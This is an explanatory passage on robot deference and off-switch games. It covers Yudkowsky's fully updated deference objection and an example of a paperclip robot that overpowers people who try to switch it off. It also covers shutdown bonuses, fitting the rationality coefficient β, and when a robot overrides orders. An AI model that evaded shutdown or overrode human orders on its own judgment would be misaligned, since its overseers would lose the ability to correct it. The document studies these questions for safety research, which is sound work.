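Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that an uncertain robot wants information about people's preferences and can respond to that information without being switched off. It could refuse to shut down, study people until it had learned all it could, and then act on what it had learned. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, because a robot that has fully updated its beliefs has no further reason to defer. A robot that expects to reach that point also has a reason to protect itself now.

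Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this. In their game, the person's answer is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and people who intervene rationally enough.

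In the ±1 example, suppose the robot can disable its switch and learn the true value of U, but loses c in utility by doing so. This option is worth 0.8 − c. Waiting for a perfectly rational person is worth 0.8, so the robot waits whenever c is above zero. For a person with β = 2, waiting is worth only 0.68, so the robot evades the switch if c is below about 0.12. Within the model, the person then gets more value than their own answers would have secured, and is harmed only if the robot learns the wrong value of U.

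*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, illustrates that danger with a robot whose hypotheses are all wrong. In its example, the robot believes people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only of the color. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favorite color, then overpowers them and makes paperclips in that color. Their answer resolves its uncertainty, but the robot never considers that people might not want paperclips.

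In a short written exchange with Yudkowsky included in the post, Russell replies that the robot will propose its action and wait unless it is already certain what the person will decide. "Keep observing" is also an action that people might object to, so the robot should ask about that too, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell adds that the paperclip robot could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want.

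Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write would then leave the robot's average estimate far from what people value. If someone did find a rule that worked, the robot would be safe because its estimate was right, and people still couldn't switch it off to fix a mistake in the rule.

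Russell's first reply is correct for a perfectly rational person but too strong for a noisy one. With β = 1, the robot in the ±1 example proceeds without asking, even though it is only 80% sure the action is good and far from certain what the person would say. The game can't establish Yudkowsky's prediction about learning rules. According to the post, the crux is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct.

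Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. If the robot's utility function gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be better off than through their own efforts. That is true if the error stays small when the robot acts on it, but Skalse and Abate's results on tiny errors in a robot's assumptions show that a designer can't assume it will.

### Putting the order first

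Both objections lead some researchers to look for a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what the robot believes about U. Benavoli and colleagues consider giving the robot a bonus for following a shutdown instruction. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by ignoring the instruction. If the robot can keep taking on new tasks, those gains add up, so no fixed bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the total is the same whatever finite task value is added to it, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

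Their solution is a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. So it never blocks a shutdown the person has ordered or causes one they haven't, but it still tries to do its task well. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions another lexicographic scheme, Nayebi's (2025), that also doesn't need the robot to be uncertain about people's preferences.

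This approach loses the appeal of the off-switch game, in which the robot could tell a sensible order to stop from a senseless one. Benavoli and colleagues assume that shutdown is simple enough for people to make no mistakes about it, so their robot would stop for the toddler as well. They argue that designers can make this acceptable by ensuring that stopping is safe, just as a qualified pilot makes it safe for an aircraft's autopilot to shut down. The robot also has to recognize the order and know which of its actions shuts it down. Carey describes a robot that confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. If shutting down were the good action, that robot would never stop, however high a priority it gave the order.

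## Setting and learning the rationality coefficient

In the examples so far, the robot already has a value for β, and that value often determines whether it obeys, overrides or waits. In practice, a designer has to choose the value or have the robot learn it. The robot can't learn β by fitting it to a person's orders alone, because the orders give information only about the product of β and the weights.

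Suppose the cautious passenger chooses a speed 1,000 times, ordering medium 665 times, fast 245 times and slow 90 times. The table shows what four possible explanations predict:

| Weight on a minute saved | Weight on a unit of risk | β | Medium | Fast | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | −4 | 0.5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 10 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
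| 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The orders rule out the last row, but the other three would fit equally well however many orders the car collected.

The difference between them matters when a robot can't rescale the weights freely or has to compare the reward with a fixed penalty, such as one for interrupting the person with a question. The robot then has to get the missing information from a source other than the orders.

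### A default of 1

The simplest option is to set β to 1, which requires no data. Ghosal and colleagues note that many methods do this implicitly by leaving β out of the formula. This is harmless if the weights can take any size, but if the designer also fixes their size, setting β to 1 assumes that the person is reliable to a particular degree.

Suppose the car requires the weights to have length 1. The cautious passenger's weights shrink from 1 and −2 to 0.45 and −0.89, so β has to rise from 1 to 2.24 to fit the same orders. A car that kept the default β of 1 would predict that the passenger orders medium speed only 49% of the time.

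If the designer instead counts risk in units a tenth as large, the original weights become 1 and −0.2, which have a length of about 1. The β that fits is then 1.02, so the default is almost right even though the passenger hasn't changed.

### Calibration on a known goal

Another option is to tell the person what to want. Ghosal and colleagues show people a calibration reward function, which the robot also knows, and ask them to make choices that score well on it. Because the robot knows what every option is worth, β is the only unknown. The estimate is the β that maximizes

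Σ [β × r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β × r(c))],

where r is the calibration reward, the outer sum runs over the person's choices and the inner sum over the options c available each time. This is the logarithm of the noisy-rational probability of everything the person chose. It reaches its maximum at the β for which the formula predicts the same average reward as the person actually earned.

For example, a designer tells a passenger that medium speed is worth 2 points, fast 1 and slow 0. In 20 orders, the passenger asks for medium 15 times, fast 4 times and slow once. These orders average 1.7 points, which matches the formula's prediction at β = 1.34. This estimate has a standard error of about 0.4, so values from about 0.6 to 2.1 are compatible with these orders.

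Even if the designer chooses test questions with the ideal gap in value between two options, 20 choices can't bring the standard error below about a third of β. If the person makes no mistakes, there is no finite estimate, because a higher β always fits better. For example, 20 correct choices between options that differ in value by 1 rule out β below about 1.8 but set no upper limit. The designer then has to impose a cap or a prior.

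Ghosal and colleagues used four randomly chosen calibration rewards with five queries each, also 20 in total. In their simulations, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average for each kind of feedback. Twenty comparisons would not allow such an accurate estimate if β were near 1, so the average probably reflects less reliable simulated people. A demonstration contains more information than a comparison because it includes many separate moves.

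Calibration also assumes that a person's β stays the same when the goal changes. Ghosal and colleagues checked this with simulated people who had a systematic bias. The best-fitting β hardly varied across reward functions for short-sighted people. It varied more for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, so a value fitted on one goal was less reliable for another.

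### The study of seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which appeared on screen as points for each tile color.

The demonstrations were deliberately hard because participants had to steer a marker across the grid with the arrow keys at six steps per second. If they didn't press a key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. Comparing two finished paths was easy, since participants had no time limit and the screen showed how many steps of each path were on each color.

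For each reward function, the robot fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four, then tried to infer the fifth. This gave 35 trials, in which Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted β with a default of 1:

| Feedback the robot learned from | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no clear difference | 0.34 |
| Whichever type the robot chose to request | much better | 0.0001 |

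People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so fitting β could improve little there. The gain from fitting β was largest when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request, because it could then ask for comparisons from a person known to be bad at demonstrations.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The test treats the 35 trials as independent, but each person contributed five, and those five reused much of the same data. If we count people instead of trials, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.016 even if all seven people benefited. Everyone also gave their demonstrations before their comparisons, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between the two.

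The study makes it plausible that fitting β helps when an awkward interface causes many mistakes. It is too small to show what values of β are typical or how much people differ. The result for comparisons also doesn't show that a default of 1 is generally safe for easy questions, because whether it is safe depends on the scale of the reward.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to put a calibration reward "into a human's head" outside a laboratory, but they note that such calibration has worked in a driving simulator.

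### Money and fixed standards

A designer who can't assign people a goal may be able to estimate β using a scale they already have, such as money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) studies how an electricity company could learn what it costs households to shift their heating or laundry to another time. The main analysis sets β to 1, but an appendix outlines how to estimate it. The company asks a household to choose between two offers with the same schedule but different payments. The probability that the household chooses the larger payment then depends only on β and the known difference between the payments. Dividing the household's estimated weights by this β converts them into money.

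This method is weak because its question is so easy. Hardly anyone would knowingly accept less money for the same schedule, so the estimate would mostly measure how often people misread the question and would be a poor guide to how reliably they compare two different schedules.

Landolt and colleagues note that the two options can differ, and that using different ones would avoid the problem. Suppose a passenger chooses medium speed over fast 73% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the fast ride is €1 cheaper. Medium speed must then be worth €1 more to them, and β is 1 per euro. This assumes that the passenger weighs a euro of discount the same as any other euro of value when choosing.

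Absolute judgments can also supply a scale. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) model the quality of an AI's answer as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, instead of using one β for everything. Comparisons between answers can't determine this scale either, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that judging answers against two fixed quality thresholds solves this. If an answer passes a threshold set at 0 in 84% of judgments and one set at 1 in 16%, its mean and spread must both be 0.5.

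A robot could similarly ask a person whether an action would be "acceptable" and whether it would be "very good". The distance between those two standards would become the unit of reward, so the method would fail if the person's standards drifted. Existing datasets mostly lack such ratings, so Fang and colleagues produced them with other reward models and AI judges instead of collecting them from people.

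### Estimating β and the reward together

If several people judge the same things, a robot can learn about their reliability without calibration. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reward for each item and a β for each worker from paid comparisons. A worker who often disagrees with the pattern in everyone else's answers gets a low β. The method then gives that worker's answers less weight when it re-estimates the rewards, and it repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

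The problem of scale remains, so Shejole and colleagues normalize the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a root-mean-square of 1. The method therefore learns only relative reliability, such as that one worker's β is twice another's.

Their model also allows a negative β for workers who deliberately answer wrongly. This creates another ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Identifying which group is answering correctly therefore requires an extra assumption, such as a prior or a starting guess that most workers are honest.

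Shejole and colleagues tested the method on 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two people in photographs was older. It put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for a model that treats all workers as equally reliable. On 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, the method scored 69.59% and the equal-reliability model scored 68.04%. An older method that also estimates each worker's reliability did slightly better than both, at 70.02%.

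These gains are small, possibly because a screening test had already removed the worst workers from the photograph dataset. The difference was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers who answered at random, always picked the same side, or gave reversed answers. Even when these made up 44% of all workers, the methods with a separate β for each worker still performed well, while simpler methods got much worse.

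The approach depends on all the workers judging the same underlying quantity. This holds when they estimate the age of a person in a photograph, but passengers can want different things from the same car. If one passenger keeps ordering "fast" where others order "medium", the disagreement doesn't show whether that passenger is careless or in a hurry. The method would suit orders with a shared aim, such as those a team of nurses gives a delivery robot.

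A robot could also compare one person's reliability in different conditions. Suppose someone choosing between A and B orders A 88% of the time when alert and 62% when tired. The log odds are about 2 and 0.5, so β is four times as high when they are alert, whatever the scale of the reward. A maximum-likelihood robot needs this ratio to combine alert and tired orders correctly. The comparison assumes that the person wants the same things when tired.

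For a single person in a single condition, a robot can fit β without a calibration goal by averaging over the reward functions the person might have. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. The fitted β depends on the size of the rewards assumed in the robot's prior, and more orders can't correct an error in that assumption.

### Averaging over possible values of β

Instead of picking one β, a robot can have a prior over β and average over it:

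P(θ | orders) ∝ P(θ) × ∫ P(orders | θ, β) P(β) dβ.

A robot that is uncertain about β should average the probability of the order over the possible values of β, which can give a different result from using the average β. Take the two-action example with a stake of 1 and a 20% prior that A is better, and suppose the robot considers β equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. A person with β = 0.5 orders the better action 62% of the time and one with β = 3 does so 95% of the time, an average of 79%. After one order for A, the robot therefore gives A a 48% chance of being better and overrides the order, as it would if it used β = 1.31. If it used the average β of 1.75 instead, it would give A a 59% chance and obey.

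For a single choice between two actions, uncertainty about β always makes an order weaker evidence than it would be if β were known to equal its average. This is because each further increase in β improves a person's reliability by less.

With more orders, the robot also learns about β. Three orders in a row for A raise the probability that β is 3 from 50% to 65%, while the sequence A, B, A lowers it from 50% to 9%. The robot can learn β from these orders only because the example fixes the stake at 1. If the stake were unknown, consistent orders could equally mean that the person cares a lot about the choice.

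The prior has the most influence in early rounds, when the robot has few orders to learn from. Averaging over β also takes more computation, which may be why practical systems with a prior on β often use it only to find a single best value.

### A value for each kind of control and each situation

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, fitted β to the commands people give a robot arm with a joystick. The arm tries to infer which of several objects the person is reaching for so that it can help. The model assigns a command a higher probability the more closely its direction matches the one the arm's own controller would generate for that object.

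Jain and Argall call this adjustable rationality. They make the rationality adjustable because people's commands can be poor for many reasons, including a clumsy interface, an impairment, an obstacle or a distraction. Jain lists an adjustable-rationality model among the subjects of a 2019 journal article with Argall on the same problem.

They ran a pilot experiment and found that β = 0.045 gave the best predictions of people's intended objects. The effect of this value depends on the unit used for angles. A command pointing the right way is 57 times as likely as one at right angles to it if the model uses degrees, but only 1.07 times as likely if it uses radians.

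Ghosal and colleagues' method finds the β that best predicts people's actions, whereas Jain and Argall's finds the one that best identifies their goals. The two values can differ if the model is wrong. For example, successive joystick commands tend to share the same error, so a robot that treats them as independent will become too confident about the goal. A lower β can partly correct for this. Fitting β to identify goals is closer to what a helpful robot needs, but the resulting value is a poorer measure of how reliable the person is.

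A single β also can't adjust to each user. Jain and Argall tested their system on 12 able-bodied novices, but assistive arms are mainly for people with impairments, whose commands may contain different errors.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, instead estimate β while the person is steering. Earlier systems of this kind typically set it to 1. For each goal the robot knows about, it computes

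β = (time steps × dimensions of control) / (2 × extra cost),

where the extra cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal, assuming they take the best route from here on. For example, suppose the person has steered in three dimensions for 20 steps. If their path has an extra cost of 5 for reaching a cup, β is 6 for the cup. If it has an extra cost of 60 for reaching a bottle, β is 0.5 for the bottle. A perfect path would make β infinite, so Zurek and colleagues add a constant to the extra cost, which comes from a prior that favors low values.

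The robot then picks the most likely goal and shares control according to that goal's β. At β = 6, the person's command gets a sixth of the weight and the robot's gets the rest. At β = 1 or below, the person has full control. This keeps the robot from taking over when someone is heading for a goal the robot doesn't know, because β is then low for every known goal.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, the point at which the robot starts to help depends on the units of cost. Without the added constant, doubling all the costs would lower a β of 1.5 to 0.75, and the robot would stop helping. Second, the rule doesn't distinguish an unknown goal from an unsteady hand, so people who have the most trouble steering towards a known goal may get the least help.

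A robot can estimate β on the spot from steering because a few seconds of movement contain many small choices. An order such as "drive fast" is a single choice. If the robot knew the reward and the person had named the best action, the best-fitting β for that order would be infinite, so the robot would have to combine many orders before it could use this method.

### A value for each judgment

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for every choice between two AI answers. A language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula converts this probability into a β between 0 and 1. The higher the probability of bias, the lower the β.

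In the main test, three out of four training choices favored a biased answer. Before training on these choices, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while training with a separate β for each choice raised it to 67.6%. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, which makes sense because lowering β for every choice doesn't change which choices count most.

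The choices were simulated. The method worked only where the judge could recognize the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four types where the judge was close to guessing.

Using this method for orders would be risky, because β depends on which answer the person chose. In the noisy-rational model, β describes the person before they choose. If it changes with the choice, the probabilities of the options no longer add up to 1, and β becomes a measure of how much the judge trusts the answer. A robot that lowered β whenever an order looked wrong would count the same doubt twice, in its prior and in β. It could then ignore exactly the orders meant to correct it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias* acknowledges a risk of paternalism, but argues that it applies the method only to errors that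 psychologists have long studied.

A robot could instead set β from the circumstances, such as time pressure or who is speaking, before it hears the order. But this also discounts good orders given in difficult conditions, so *Mitigating Cognitive Bias* looks at the chosen answer.

### Habit and attention

Letting β vary between choices also makes the identification problem worse. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log odds of choosing one option over another as

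default + β × difference in value,

where β measures how much attention the person pays to that particular comparison, and the default is any tendency to choose an option regardless of its value, such as habit. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three quantities. If a passenger orders medium speed over fast 73% of the time, the log odds are 1, and all of these explanations fit:

| Value of medium minus value of fast | β | Default towards medium | Explanation |
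| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | mild preference, normal attention |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | strong preference, little attention |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | prefers fast, but usually says "medium" |

Without defaults, the choices show which option in each pair the person prefers, but not by how much. If β is also the same for every pair, the choices determine the rewards up to scale, as in the basic model. With defaults, even which option the person prefers is uncertain, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

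Assuming a single β when attention varies can make a robot rank options wrongly. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but people pay much more attention when comparing B with C. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority choose the better option in every pair, yet a model with one β ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises B's estimated value.

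Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes between pairs of AI models on the website Chatbot Arena. The best-fitting single set of rewards left 4.2% of the variation in the votes unexplained, measured by weighted squared log odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The difference is statistically significant, but Xing points out that combining votes from different people on different questions could also cause it.

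Xing's result is about comparisons, but the mathematics applies to any two actions that a person could have ordered. Defaults may well be stronger for orders than for comparisons, because a person giving an order has to think of an action without being shown the options and may repeat what they said last time. A designer therefore can't tell from a log of past orders how reliable a person is without knowing something about their habits or what they wanted.

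### What a calibration for orders would involve

No published study seems to fit β to spoken or written orders. Existing estimates come from comparisons, demonstrations and joystick commands. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that β can differ greatly between kinds of feedback, even for the same person, so a designer who wants a value for orders would have to measure it.

Ghosal and colleagues' method would be a natural starting point. The designer could tell passengers how many points each minute and each unit of risk is worth, pay them according to their score, and have them give orders in their own words through the car's usual interface. During the test, the car should carry out every order exactly as given, so passengers have no reason to adjust their orders to what they expect the car to do.

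The test should also vary which action is best, so that the designer can separate β from habit. Suppose a passenger orders medium speed 95% of the time when it is worth 1 more than fast, and orders fast 73% of the time when fast is worth 1 more. The log odds for medium are about 3 and −1. Their midpoint, 1, is the passenger's habitual bias towards medium, and half the distance between them, 2, is β.

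Some of the questions should have high stakes, to test whether mistakes become as rare as the formula predicts. With β = 2 and no default, a person choosing between two actions that differ by 3 should make a mistake once in about 400 orders. If slips cause errors 5% of the time whatever the stakes, 60 such orders would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The designer should also compare what people said with what the car's speech recognizer transcribed, since recognition errors don't depend on the value of the action and so count as slips.

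Estimating β precisely takes many orders. Suppose a person chooses the better of two actions 15 times out of 20, with a stake of 1. The estimate of β is 1.10, but the data are compatible with values from about 0.1 to 2.1. That range includes 1.39, the point at which the robot in the two-action example starts to obey, so 20 orders aren't enough to determine what the robot should do. Narrowing the range to 0.3 on either side of the estimate would take about 230 orders at that stake, or about 120 with the most informative stakes. Pooling data from many people would reduce the number of orders each person has to give, but only if they are similarly reliable.

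Even a precise value for the coefficient might not apply in daily life. People may pay less attention to points in a test than to their own safety, or they may find it easier to follow a reward function on a screen than to work out what they want.

Calibrating β in a test with a known goal has one advantage over fitting it to people's everyday orders. The designer knows everything that affects the score, so an order that looks like a mistake is more likely to be one, and less likely to reflect a preference the robot can't observe.

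## Mistaken orders that are not random errors

In the noisy-rational formula, mistakes are random, become rarer as the stakes grow, and are independent of one another, so a robot can outperform a person by averaging over many orders. Both assumptions, about stakes and independence, can fail when a mistake has a lasting cause. A bias may push the person's orders in the same wrong direction every time, or the person may choose well but lack a fact that the robot has.

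### Errors that repeat

In one reasoning problem that Enke and colleagues set, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a screening test is positive for 80% of them and for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but people consistently give answers that are too high. Averaging many such answers would give a precise but wrong estimate. A doctor who reasoned this way might repeatedly order the same unnecessary treatment, and a robot that counted the orders would become increasingly confident that they were correct.

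*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the robot already knows the commuter's reward function, the noisy-rational model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. In their model, the person picks one policy and sticks to it, so past choices help predict later ones.

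They tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human players and needed far less data.

A model with the wrong β can predict behavior badly and still rank the options correctly, so Laidlaw and Dragan go too far in concluding that a model that can't explain behavior when the reward is known can't recover the reward from behavior either. But habits change how much a robot should learn from repeated orders. If a person makes one noisy-rational choice between two actions and then keeps ordering the same one out of habit, ten identical orders are no more informative than one. A robot using the basic model would multiply the odds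 that the person prefers that action by e^β ten times.

### A short-sighted passenger

Suppose a passenger regularly makes the same trip, and the car can take either of two roads. One starts clear but ends in a traffic jam, while the other is steady throughout. The clear start adds 2 to the passenger's reward. The jam subtracts 3 for someone who hates jams, making that road worse than the steady one by 1. It subtracts only 1 for someone who tolerates them, making that road better by 1. This passenger hates jams, and the car initially assigns a 90% probability to that.

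The passenger is short-sighted and considers only the first stretch of road when giving an order. With β = 1, they order the jammed road 88% of the time, as would a short-sighted passenger who tolerated jams. The orders therefore contain no information about whether the passenger tolerates jams, and a car that knew about the short-sightedness would remain 90% sure. A car that uses the noisy-rational model assumes the passenger has taken the jam into account, so each order for the jammed road multiplies its odds that they tolerate jams by e^β.

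| Orders in a row for the jammed road | Belief that the passenger tolerates jams, β = 1 | Same belief, β = 0.315 | Same belief, short-sightedness known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| 3 | 69% | 22% | 10% |
| 5 | 94% | 35% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 72% | 10% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 98% | 10% |

At β = 1, the car correctly overrides the first two orders, then obeys from the third on. An occasional order for the steady road only delays the switch to obeying, because the passenger orders the jammed road much more often.

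The false belief can also do more harm than blind obedience. An obedient car takes the jammed road only when the passenger orders it, but a car that has concluded that the passenger tolerates jams will choose jammed roads even when the passenger has given no order.

The car might get the β of 0.315 by calibrating on a known goal. Suppose a quarter of the test questions involve a drawback that comes later, like the jam, and the stake is always 1. The passenger is right 12% of the time on these questions and 73% on the rest, or 58% overall, which corresponds to β = 0.315. With this value, the car doesn't start obeying until the seventh order, but it still ends up with the wrong belief. No single β describes this passenger on both kinds of question. If every test question were of the first kind, the best-fitting β would be −2, because the passenger would usually order the worse road.

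### Fitting β to a biased person

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, others focused on the most extreme moment of an experience, and optimists and pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were. All of them chose noisily, with β = 1, based on their distorted view of each action's value.

A robot then learned from their demonstrations with β set to 1, with a fitted β, or with the true model of the bias. Fitting β reduced the robot's regret (the reward it lost by acting on what it had inferred) for short-sighted people and for those who focused on extreme moments. It made little difference for optimists, and regret increased as the bias grew stronger. Even where fitting helped, the robot often did much worse than one with the true model.

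Ghosal and colleagues identify two reasons for this. When people were very optimistic or pessimistic, the noisy-rational model could not match their behavior well with any reward function. When people were extremely short-sighted, many reward functions matched about equally well, so the robot couldn't tell which was correct. The model described these short-sighted people's behavior accurately, but the robot still inferred the reward less well than it would have with the true model of their behavior.

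### When a known bias helps

*Human irrationality* models more biases by changing the Bellman update, the standard way to calculate a situation's value from the immediate reward and the value of what follows. For example, changing the outcome probabilities produces optimism, and stopping the calculation after a few steps produces short-sightedness.

If the robot knows the exact bias, biased behavior can be more informative than perfectly rational behavior. In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function was. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. The table shows how much of its initial uncertainty the robot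 removed by watching them, where 1.386 would mean that it had identified the reward function with certainty:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Uncertainty removed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

Noise can help in a similar way. A perfectly rational passenger always orders A, whether they prefer it by 1 or by 3. A passenger with β = 1 orders it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a long record of their orders shows how strong the preference is.

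These benefits depend on the robot having the right model. When *Human irrationality* tested a robot that wrongly assumed people were noisy-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. The robot assumed β = 10, so overconfidence may explain part of the error. In the jam example, a car with that β would assign 99.96% probability to the wrong answer after one order.

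A robot that knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength often did better than one that assumed noise. In the jam example, suppose the car assumes that the passenger gives later consequences a quarter of their proper weight, when the passenger actually ignores them. After ten orders to take the jammed road, this car assigns a 22% probability to the passenger tolerating jams, compared with 99.96% for the noisy-rational car.

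All these results come from simulated people, because researchers can't directly observe a real person's reward function to check what the robot has inferred. A designer also has to know which bias to include, because a short-sighted passenger who hates jams can give the same orders as a far-sighted one who tolerates them.

### Orders based on different information

A person with no bias can still give a bad order. Suppose a passenger tells the car to take the usual bridge, which is worth 1 more than a detour when the bridge is open. The order is sensible given what the passenger knows, but the car has just learned that the bridge is closed, so going there would be worth 10 less than the detour.

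The basic model calculates the probability of this order as if the passenger knew about the closure. At β = 1, it predicts that a passenger who just wants to get to work would order the bridge only about once in 22,000 times. Suppose the car assigns a 0.1% prior probability that the passenger wants to visit the closed bridge. For such a passenger, going there would be worth 1 more than the detour. After the order, that probability rises to 94%, and the car drives to the bridge.

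The car can avoid this by calculating each action's value from the passenger's point of view:

P(order a) ∝ exp(β × expected value of a, given what the person knows).

If the passenger doesn't know about the closure, both types of passenger are equally likely to order the bridge, so the probability that they want to visit it stays at 0.1% and the car takes the detour. Milli and colleagues show that the optimal robot always obeys a perfectly rational person, but their model assumes that the person knows the true state of the world. Without that assumption, even a perfectly rational person can give orders that the robot should override.

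The robot may also lack information that the human has. Suppose the passenger hears by phone that the road ahead may be flooded, checks, and orders a detour. The detour is worth 5 more than staying on the road if there is a flood and 1 less if there isn't. The car initially assigns a flood a probability of 5%. If its model assumes that the passenger knows whether there is a flood and has a β of 2, the order raises that probability to 31%, which makes the detour the better choice. If the model treats only the passenger's preferences as uncertain, it can explain the order only as a mistake or a liking for long drives.

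A robot that uses this approach must model what the person knows as well as what they want. That creates another ambiguity, because the same order may reflect an unusual preference or a false belief.

### When both sides have private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to a person and an assistant who each know something the other doesn't. Both want the same outcome and the person is perfectly rational, so any failure by the assistant to defer comes from missing information, not from random errors by the person.

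In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer has. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
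| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. They do best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and wait only if it has modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern. They still refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, but the average value rises to 1.75.

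Noise in the person's decision makes this difference larger. With β = 1, always waiting is worth about 0.75, while the best arrangement is still worth 1.73. The person makes more mistakes when they don't know which code they are approving, because uncertainty lowers the expected stakes.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without losing value if its observations add nothing to the person's. If the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, when the person knows only the first digit of the operating system's version number, the assistant waits for both types of code. When the person knows the full number, the assistant runs one type immediately. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, because the assistant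 now asks only about the other type, and the person can make better use of that question.

Letting the person and the assistant communicate can also make the assistant defer less if their messages are limited. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to them without any loss. This suggests that a robot should share relevant information where possible before considering an override.

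These results assume that both sides know each other's strategies. Garber and colleagues also study a person who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to wait. Giving this person more information can make the outcome worse, because they may act on it in ways that don't fit what the assistant is doing.

### When the person ignores a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines a similar problem, in which the person knows their own reward function and the robot knows whether its proposed action is safe. In this model too, the person chooses the best response given their beliefs, with no noisy-rational error.

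In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf's bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab would be worth −840 on average. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. They value a safe grab at 430, so they expect a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

Asking for approval carries a penalty of 100. If the operator doesn't treat the question as a warning, they will approve the grab, since they still expect to gain from it. They would intervene only if they thought a hazard was more than about 34% likely. The robot predicts this approval and doesn't ask, and the stack of goods will probably fall.

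If both sides understand that the robot asks for confirmation only when it has detected a hazard, the operator can infer from the question that the robot should be stopped, however unlikely a hazard seemed before. If the robot also asked about safe grabs, its questions would be weaker evidence of a hazard, so frequent requests for confirmation can make the important ones less useful.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the hazard from accidents or from the robot's questions. Learning from accidents is quick but harmful in this example, since each grab has a 90% chance of an accident that reveals the problem. Tong also considers an operator who takes a question into account only from the next round on. With this operator, a robot that always asks when it has detected a hazard has to accept one bad outcome before its questions have an effect.

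The failure occurs partly because the robot can only act or ask. If it could also decline to grab the item, it could prevent the accident without persuading anyone, although it doesn't know for certain that the operator would object to the risk.

### Refusing only harmful orders

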